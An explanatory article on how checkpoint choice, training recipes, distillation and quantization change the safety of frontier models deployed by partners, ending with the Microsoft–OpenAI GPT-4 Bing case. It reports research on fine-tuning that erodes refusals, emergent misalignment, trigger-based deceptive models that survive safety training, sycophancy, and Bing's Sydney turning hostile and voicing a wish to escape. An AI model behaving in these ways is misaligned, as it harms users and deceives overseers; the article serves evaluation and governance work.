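# Checkpoint Choice and Model Lineage When Partners Deploy Frontier AI Models

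## How a training run becomes the model people use

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. A few companies train these models, and many more put them into products such as search engines, code editors, phone assistants, and office software. In a partner deployment, a company other than the developer puts the developer's model, or one trained from it, into its own product.

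A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that, together with the model's architecture, determine how it responds. The developer saves these weights many times during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. It can then train a checkpoint further in different ways. The data, methods, order and settings used to turn a checkpoint into a product model make up the recipe. Two systems can share a name but differ in checkpoint, recipe or both.

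This section uses an invented model, Heron, to explain where the versions come from. The real figures are mostly from open projects, because the companies with the strongest models publish little about their training runs.

### From random numbers to an assistant

Heron's weights start random. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text and code. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Each adjustment is one step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

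Machines fail during such a run, and sometimes the learning itself goes wrong, so developers save checkpoints as they go. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models in unusual detail. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and kept some for the long term, usually one every 5,000 steps. Over the 450,000 pre-training steps of its largest model, the team went back past the latest checkpoint to an earlier one 40 times, 35 of them after a sudden spike in the loss, the measure of prediction error. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Resuming from step 199,500 mostly reproduced the spike, and the team got past that point only by returning to step 196,000. The finished model therefore descends from one path through the run, and the team abandoned the other branches.

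Many developers follow pre-training with mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data and longer documents. The K2 Team started this stage from the averaged weights of the last few pre-training checkpoints, rather than the weights from any single step.

Heron can now continue almost any text, but nobody has trained it to be a good assistant. The developer does that in post-training, which starts from a checkpoint called the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, as *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model produces answers or actions, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm updates the weights to raise the expected score. This process repeats, and the scores can come from human preferences, another AI model, or checks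 such as running the code that the model wrote.

Safety training uses much the same tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback, training on a written set of principles, and the training of selected character traits. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) These methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of chemistry or French. A checkpoint saved before safety training has that knowledge but lacks the trained caution.

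The order of the stages varies. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a common order, in which supervised fine-tuning comes first, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. For its largest model, the K2 Team did nearly the reverse. It made five copies of the mid-trained model and trained each separately with reinforcement learning, in areas such as search and tool use. It then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning aimed at weaknesses found in the merged model.

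Each of those copies is a derived model, which means it starts from another model's weights, which someone then trains, merges or compresses. A model can also descend from another through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the other model's outputs without copying any weights. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a small voice model from July 2026, as distilled.

### Choosing the version to release

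By the end of post-training, Heron exists in dozens of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the last one is not necessarily the best. Extra training can improve one skill and damage another, and scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) shows how small the differences between checkpoints can be. The two models that shipped came from steps 690 and 590 of their reinforcement learning runs, and the developers chose them partly by using a quick test of 19 cases. Scores in those runs never fell below 14, and both shipped checkpoints had the top score in their run. A difference of one or two on 19 cases can easily be luck, though each run had a stretch of consecutive checkpoints that scored 18 or better.

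Published scores may not be enough for even the developer to choose a checkpoint. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a small model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers compared five late checkpoints and released step 2,000, the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. According to the paper, a reader who repeats the comparison from the published numbers "will land on step 2,200". Nothing suggests that the choice is easier to reconstruct for a frontier model, since outsiders see less of how it was developed.

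Older checkpoints can also remain useful as starting points for post-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports results for two checkpoints of one model, saved after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. After post-training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. This is one comparison on one model, but it gives a developer a reason to keep both checkpoints and a partner a reason to ask which one it is getting.

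Before release, Heron's developer tests several versions for safety, including some with their safeguards deliberately removed. If a tester asks Heron how to grow a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, the tester still can't tell whether it could have given working instructions. If it could, a user who got around the refusal would get them. Developers therefore measure dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to decline harmful requests. To find out how Heron responds to ordinary users, they need to test the version with that training.

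Anthropic tested both kinds for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, at several points in training, along with the final release candidates. Different versions turned out to be strongest in different areas, some in questions about weapons and others in hacking or autonomous work. To be cautious, the company compiled the scores that any version had achieved into one report for the people overseeing the decision. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decided which level of safeguards the models required. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model. It also means that the compiled scores, taken together, need not describe any model that ever existed. (The card's own results come from the final, deployed models unless it specifies otherwise.)

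### From release candidate to product

After the developer approves a version of Heron, engineers usually make it cheaper to run. One common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and can slightly change the model's answers. The K2 Team published 23 quantized builds of its six models alongside 380 checkpoints.

The developer then gives Heron an identifier that customers can put in their software. The identifier can be for a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or it can be an alias, which the developer can point at different snapshots over time. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, because Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation on. For example,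 `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a fixed snapshot.

OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias changes by design. It points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's documentation, and the company's changelog lists releases or updates under that name on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. OpenAI recommends snapshots for consistent behavior, but the only snapshot it lists for `chat-latest` is `chat-latest` itself, so customers who use the alias have no fixed version to choose.

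Even with a fixed snapshot, users never interact with the weights alone. A system prompt, which users normally do not see, gives the model instructions before the conversation begins. Filters, often small models known as classifiers, check requests and answers and can block them. A router may decide which model handles a request. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) treat changes to these parts as a separate layer from changes to the weights and point out that governance rules mostly apply to the weights.

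Developers can release the same model as two products with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved how the model handled harmful requests. A partner that uses the same weights with its own system prompt may not get that improvement.

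### Four forms of partner deployment

Suppose an office-software company wants Heron in its product. There are four basic ways to get it there, and they divide control differently.

| What the partner does | Who chooses the checkpoint | Who can change the recipe | Who can test the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the developer's API | The developer; the partner picks from the identifiers on offer | The developer; the partner controls its own prompts and filters | The developer in full; the partner from outside |
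| Hosts the developer's finished weights | The developer, by deciding what to hand over | The developer, up to the handover; the host controls the serving setup | The developer before the handover; the host as served |
| Trains an earlier checkpoint | The developer decides what to offer; the partner picks from that | The partner, from that checkpoint onward | The partner; the developer only if the contract allows it |
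| Trains on the developer's outputs | The partner, for its own model | The partner | The partner; the developer only as an outsider |

An API (application programming interface) lets the partner's software send each request to the developer's servers and receive the answer. The partner can run any number of test prompts on its own product, but it cannot inspect the weights, and it would need special permission to see a helpful-only version. Contracts can limit testing further. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine developers and found that six either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competing uses in language that might be broad enough to cover it.

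Hosting puts the weights on the partner's machines, and the partner is often a cloud company that resells access to others. Customers can find it hard to distinguish this from API access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists the company's own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock as routes to one model. Google Cloud sells Claude in a "Google managed" form. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it has also offered an "Anthropic managed" form since October 22, 2026, in which Anthropic operates the service and Google handles access and billing. Who operates the service matters because the same model can behave differently when a host adds its own components. Azure, for instance, applies a content filter by default that Abraham and Bucknall did not find in OpenAI's own API.

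Training an earlier checkpoint gives the partner far more freedom, but how early it can start depends on the developer. Some developers publish only the final weights, while others publish every training stage, checkpoint and piece of data, which *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the "model flow". *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with a separate download for each post-training stage, so anyone can inspect the model's lineage. A developer with closed models can offer selected checkpoints under contract, as Amazon does through its Nova Forge service. If the office-software company takes Heron as it stood after mid-training, it gets none of Heron's safety training, which came later. It has to supply its own, and the tests in Heron's system card then describe a different model trained from the same checkpoint.

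In distillation, the partner trains a different model on Heron's answers. Heron's developer hands over no weights and may not know this is happening, although its terms may forbid using the service to build a competitor. The developer influences the checkpoint only by deciding which version of Heron produces the answers. If the partner collected the answers through an alias, it may be unable to tell later which version produced them.

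Products can combine these forms. A company might start from one developer's published weights, train them partly on another developer's outputs, and rent a cloud host to serve the result. A partner can also deploy a model before its developer publishes documentation for it. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing in February 2023, weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card.

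Suppose Heron's system card reports that the model refuses nearly all harmful requests. Someone using the office software may be talking to the snapshot that was tested, the same weights with another company's filters, a model that branched off from Heron before safety training began, or a separate model trained on Heron's answers. Readers of the system card therefore need to know which version the claim describes and who is responsible when the product behaves differently.

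## How the choice of checkpoint and recipe changes behaviour

If every version of Heron behaved alike, a partner would have no reason to ask which one it had. The case for asking rests on three claims:

1. An evaluation is evidence about the version that someone tested.
2. Versions that come from one training run can differ in ways that matter for safety.
3. The size of a change in training does not reliably predict the size of the change in behaviour.

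If all three hold, a test result for one version applies to another only with further support, such as a new test on the second version or a reason to think the difference between them doesn't affect the behaviour in question.

Nobody disputes the claim about evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because a test of one version is also some evidence about its close relatives. The question is how much. The other two claims are empirical, and since 2023 researchers have tested them directly, mostly by running the same safety test on a chat model before and after a small change. Most of the models are open and far smaller than frontier ones, so the exact numbers below should not be applied to Heron.

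### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem well known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two models with safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and trained each for one pass over Alpaca, a common dataset of harmless instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after this training, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a second harmless dataset, had a similar but smaller effect. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

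Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models. Most runs were small, with 200 steps on 1,600 harmless examples, and used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In 84 of the 138 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with between 34% and 59% after the nine LoRA runs that weakened its refusals.

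The type of data mattered a great deal. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, while mathematics word problems and medical questions mostly changed refusal by only a few points. But the word problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Cao and colleagues also repeated each run with three random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order of the examples. Runs with the same model, data and settings differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so even a complete description of the recipe can leave a sizeable difference unexplained.

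Findings also conflict on which data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same set of word problems substantially weakened its refusals, but in Cao and colleagues' experiments the model kept its refusals after that training. The two teams used different training setups and tests, which may fully explain the conflict. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the choice of test prompts and of the judge that scores the answers. Either way, a partner can't assume that a dataset is safe for its model because it was safe for someone else's.

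### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways nobody had asked for, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team called this effect of fine-tuning emergent misalignment.

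In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent it implies matters. The affected models still typically refused openly harmful requests, so a partner that had trained Heron this way and re-run only the refusal test would have seen little wrong.

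The effect is less common than the first result suggested. The team had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another replication on open models that found rates well under 1%, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. However, Betley and colleagues report a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. The effect looks real but inconsistent, and researchers still disagree about its cause, according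 to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

The most useful results on checkpoint choice come from following a single run. Betley and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 training steps. Misalignment scores for models trained on flawed code and models trained on secure code began to diverge after about step 40, while their coding skill was still improving, so the team concluded that stopping early was unlikely to be a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded nearly the opposite. In one of their runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 with no detectable misalignment, which then rose sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could stop at a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and still passed the misalignment test.

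The optimistic reading needs some care, because a checkpoint passed if it showed no statistically significant misalignment, and that test can miss a small effect. Also, when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. But both teams found that checkpoints a few dozen steps apart, or fewer, can differ in behaviour the training did not target, which strongly supports the claim that versions from one run can differ in ways that matter.

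### Traits that pass between relatives

Distillation can also pass on a teacher model's traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

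Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The team made a misaligned teacher by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666, from its output. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. When the student was trained on the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for controls, even though the team had filtered out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

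Teacher models passed traits to student models when both started from the same base model or from closely matched ones, but mostly did not otherwise. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the only different models that passed traits to each other, and they reportedly share a starting point.

Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose that teacher and student both begin with the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$, towards some goal. If the student then takes a small step, $\Delta_S$, to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all, it follows that

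$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \ge 0$$

The theorem guarantees that when student and teacher share a starting point, a small first step of distillation never moves the student against the teacher's change. Except in a vanishingly rare case, that step also makes the student better at the teacher's goal. The guarantee does not hold for different starting points or extend to the many steps of real distillation. In open models the effect was less consistent, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all.

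Suppose the office-software company trains its own model on Heron's answers. If its model also began as a Heron checkpoint, it could pick up a trait of the Heron version that wrote the answers that no inspection of the answers would reveal. A model that began from an unrelated one is unlikely to pick up traits this way. The company needs to know the ancestry of both models to tell which case applies.

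### Compression, merging and the size of a change

Quantization can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even though it involves no new training data. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format across six small models. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A company that checked only quality would have approved all nine. The danger came mostly from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, while several milder formats changed refusal rates by less than 3 points.

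Refusal doesn't always fall, however. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 manipulative test prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. In a different stress test, 24.2% of answers from a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B were harmful, up from 18.0% for the original.

Kaya's experiment is also the cleanest test of whether the size of a change predicts its effect. Rounding the weights adds a small error to each one. Kaya shuffled those errors, or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size, and applied them to the original models. Individual copies shifted by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero, so the direction of the original shift came from the specific pattern of errors. When Kaya kept that pattern and scaled it up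 or down, behaviour changed almost in proportion. With the errors at half size, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often.

So the size of a change is informative when the direction stays the same, but much less so when comparing different changes. Even within one run, behaviour may not change in proportion to the number of steps. In Cao and colleagues' runs that weakened refusal, a typical model's harmful compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps. This is a problem for any rule that uses the amount of training to decide which changes matter, such as the EU's one-third compute threshold, because all of these runs were tiny compared with the original training. The content of training data can also matter more than its volume, as Anthropic found when it accidentally left one dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training.

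A server can also compress the KV cache, the model's working memory of a conversation, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that safety behaviour in eleven models broke down suddenly at a compression level between 6 bits and 2 bits, depending on the model, and that a standard measure of prediction quality did not detect the breakdown.

The effects of merging are harder to judge. Developers do merge models, as the K2 Team did with its five specialist copies, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of the models it was made from had. But according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), nobody has systematically measured how resistance to manipulation varies across merging methods. Its experiment tested four methods on a model with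 one billion parameters, which is too limited to support conclusions about frontier models.

### Abilities carry over better than tendencies

Developers can reasonably object to much of this, because the most serious claims in a system card are usually about ability, such as whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A model learns what it knows from trillions of tokens, and a few hundred more training steps rarely add or remove much of that knowledge. If abilities change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, a developer can measure them once and apply the result to many versions.

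The experiments above mostly support this. The students in Cloud and colleagues' study lost only 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while picking up their teachers' preferences. Cao and colleagues show the contrast inside a single model. Before fine-tuning, they built a probe, a simple statistical test that reads a model's internal activity and sorts harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request it separated the two almost perfectly every time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The information was still there, and the models refused less anyway. (A probe shows what information is present, and can't show that the model uses it.)

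The reply has limits, because models that are close before post-training may not be close after it, as the science scores of the two checkpoints in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* show. Partners also often fine-tune specifically to add an ability. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that this can unintentionally raise risk when a legitimate skill also has harmful uses. An ability result is safest to reuse for skills that the new training doesn't affect.

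Small modifications can change a model's tendencies, meaning what it is inclined to do among the things it can do. A plausible reason is that the model can already produce both the refusal and the instructions, so a small modification can change which one it gives. This explanation fits what happened to refusal in the fine-tuning and compression experiments, but it is not established.

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users, is a partial exception. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every released stage of training. On all three tests, the checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning already had at least 85% of the final model's sycophancy score, so testing that checkpoint alone would have given a fair idea of the finished model. Later stages still changed scores by between −10.8 and +13.9 points, and the direction depended on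 both the model and the test. SmolLM3, for example, became less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure but agreed with users' opinions as often as before.

The evidence on deception is thinner, but it suggests that deception can appear quickly and persist through safety training. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, its score on a deception test worsened by 23.1 points, the largest change on any of their six tests. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared. The behaviour survived every standard safety method they then tried. A tester who didn't know the trigger could miss the behaviour both before and after the safety training.

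Training can also change one tendency much more than another. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested a training method that, in one model, cut sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary fine-tuning but raised refusal by only 2.1%, both in relative terms. Comparisons across models also suggest that a model's ability is a poor guide to its tendencies. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how well models kept to what a user wanted on two sets of tasks. Ability explained 43% and 50% of the differences between models, and a component unrelated to ability explained another 39%.

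Heron, the office-software company, can therefore reasonably rely on what the system card reports about dangerous knowledge, unless its own training touches that subject. But it should not assume that its version still refuses nearly all harmful requests.

### Forecasting the effect

Testing costs money, so it would help to know in advance which recipes are risky. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as sycophancy or deception. They scored forecasters by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Leading AI models that just read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system, in which an AI model inspects and rates the dataset and a statistical model combines those ratings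 with other signals, scored 0.80.

Which dataset was used mattered more than the model or the type of fault, which is a practical reason for partners to record what they trained on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used the starting model's internal activity to partly predict its alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. A score of 0.80 is good enough for deciding what to test first but not for skipping the test, especially as Chen and colleagues measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

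### How many prompts would reveal a fall in refusals?

Suppose Heron refuses 95% of harmful requests, according to its system card. The office-software company fine-tunes Heron on 1,600 of its own customer conversations, about the amount of data in Cao and colleagues' smaller runs, and wants to know whether the refusal rate has fallen.

It should not simply test its new version and compare the result with the published 95%. Its prompts, system prompt and judge will differ from the developer's, and any of these could produce a gap. It should run the same new prompts on the original Heron and on its own version. If $p_1$ is the original refusal rate and $p_2$ the rate after the fall, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

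$$n \approx 6.2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 6.2 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the given size.

| Fall in refusal rate | Prompts needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 6,400 |
| 95% to 93% | 1,700 |
| 95% to 90% | 340 |
| 95% to 85% | 110 |
| 95% to 75% | 36 |

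A few dozen prompts are enough to detect a 20-point fall in the refusal rate, which was common in the Alpaca runs, so there is little excuse for missing one. A 5-point fall, from 95% to 90%, doubles the number of harmful answers, and detecting it takes a test set about the size of the one Qi and colleagues used. Very small falls take many more prompts to detect, and they matter most when the refusal rate starts out high. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles the number of harmful answers, and detecting it takes about 1,800 prompts for each version.

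The company can test fewer prompts if it compares the two versions prompt by prompt. If 7% of prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 2% switch back, about 220 prompts are enough to detect the 5-point fall in refusals, instead of 340. The company should look at the net change rather than individual switches. Kaya found that very mild compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in one stress test while leaving the overall rate roughly unchanged.

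A test with 50 prompts would usually miss a 5-point fall in refusal, so finding no significant fall doesn't show that there was none. The company can set a margin in advance, as Kaya did with 5 points, and claim that refusal didn't fall meaningfully only if the whole range of plausible values for the change lies within that margin. If refusal hasn't changed, testing each version on about 240 prompts gives the company an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 5 points or more.

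The result applies only to that fine-tuned version. If the company retrains on the same data with a new seed, it needs to run the test again.

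## Who decides what a partner releases: Microsoft, OpenAI and GPT-4 in Bing

Once the office-software company has tested its version of Heron, somebody has to decide whether customers get it. Authority to release is the recognised power to approve or stop the release of a particular version. It differs from the power to supply a checkpoint (to hand over the weights or give a partner access to them) and the power to alter one, whether by further training or by changing the prompts and filters around it.

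The three powers can be split between companies. Heron's developer might supply a checkpoint, let the partner train it and keep a veto over the result, or it might keep no say at all. A formal veto may also be hard to enforce. Once the weights are on the partner's servers, the partner can release the model to users without permission, and the developer may only find out afterwards.

Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, led to an unusually public dispute over these powers. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that a few Microsoft teams had access to OpenAI's code and weights, while most of the company had to treat OpenAI like any other vendor.

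### From the India tests to the March announcement

The name Sydney is older than GPT-4. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020 (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). According to a later Microsoft blog post, OpenAI shared its next-generation GPT model with the company in the summer of 2022.

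On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but they resemble the ones that made Bing notorious three months later. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who came across the post in February, said the Microsoft representative who replied had no idea what was going on.

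GPT-4's part in the India tests took much longer to become public. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge and without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that summarised the investigation, Microsoft first denied and later confirmed that the test had used GPT-4. The dates fit Gupta's complaint but don't prove that GPT-4 wrote those replies, because several models were called Sydney.

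According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, but its leadership didn't know about the test at the time. These could both be true if the advice came from lower down in the company, or if Microsoft later went ahead without telling OpenAI.

Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Within days, people were posting hostile and bizarre conversations with it. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months ago* reported that Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search, said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose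 that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

After OpenAI announced GPT-4 in mid-March, Microsoft confirmed that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already tried "an early version" of the model, according to *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023). Microsoft added that Bing would benefit as OpenAI updated the model, so the version in Bing would keep changing.

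Three months later, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft early in 2023 to move more slowly. OpenAI had warned of the risk of releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training, and said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time, but Microsoft went ahead with the release.

The same article makes it harder to see OpenAI as the cautious partner. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, and some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing. Salespeople from the two companies also sometimes pitched the same customers. Within about three months, each company had launched a chatbot despite doubts at the other, and apparently neither could stop its partner.

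### Which version of GPT-4 Bing ran

Microsoft confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 since the February launch, but didn't identify the checkpoint or describe its post-training. GPT-4 may not have produced every answer, because Microsoft's (2023) submission to the UK AI Safety Summit described Bing Chat as running on "a variety of advanced Microsoft and OpenAI technologies", with GPT-4 among them.

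OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 covers two versions. GPT-4-early was fine-tuned to follow instructions but had few safety measures. GPT-4-launch was trained further to be more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI mostly used the early version to show what could go wrong and the launch version to show how much the safety work had helped. The card doesn't specify which version Bing ran, so Microsoft's "early version" may not have been GPT-4-early. Bing could also have run a third version that Microsoft had trained further.

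OpenAI said that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, and that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Those claims describe the GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in March, so we can infer little from them about Bing in February.

The best-known theory about Bing's version came from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. Willison summarised it in February 2023 in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. Branwen suspected that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from before the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used for ChatGPT, and had rushed it to market to beat Google. Branwen suggested that OpenAI might not have wanted to share the expensive data it had collected for that training.

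The Wall Street Journal's report of a model that needed more training fits this theory. So does a 2023 comment to The Atlantic by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said that before its final training, GPT-4 could come up with "crazy, manipulative things" when someone asked how to persuade a person to date them.

A December 2023 article in The New Yorker seems to contradict Branwen. It reported that Microsoft's own testers found that GPT-4 could convincingly role-play a predator grooming a child, and that Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering at the company, ordered new safeguards. Hundreds of workers then compared pairs of answers from Microsoft's version, and the company trained the model on their choices, a process known as RLHF.

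Most of this can be reconciled, because Branwen was asking whether the model lacked *OpenAI's* human-feedback training, while The New Yorker described Microsoft's. The phrase "more training" also doesn't specify how much the model had already had. It remains unclear when Microsoft did its training. If it came before the launch, it failed to prevent the hostile conversations, but if most of it came afterwards, the February model may have had very little.

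Bing's first model had probably received less of OpenAI's safety training than the model OpenAI announced in March. Branwen's stronger claim, that it had received none, is plausible but unproven, and Bing's behaviour can't settle it. A chatbot could turn hostile because a stage of training was missing or because it was badly executed, and the experiments on fine-tuning show that a small change can have a large effect. The system prompt and the length of the conversation may also have contributed. Microsoft's first remedy was to shorten conversations, which doesn't change the weights.

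### The Deployment Safety Board

According to Microsoft's summit submission, the company and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. A model that crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Teams from both companies prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing. The review also covered efforts to find out what the model could do.

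Microsoft then ran a second review on its own, of the model inside the finished product. This division of work is sensible because filters and prompts may or may not make a product safer than the bare model. For Bing, Microsoft says that its experts tested the model with OpenAI and then tested the application over numerous rounds before the limited release. If so, either the testers missed the hostile conversations, or they found the problem and the February launch went ahead anyway.

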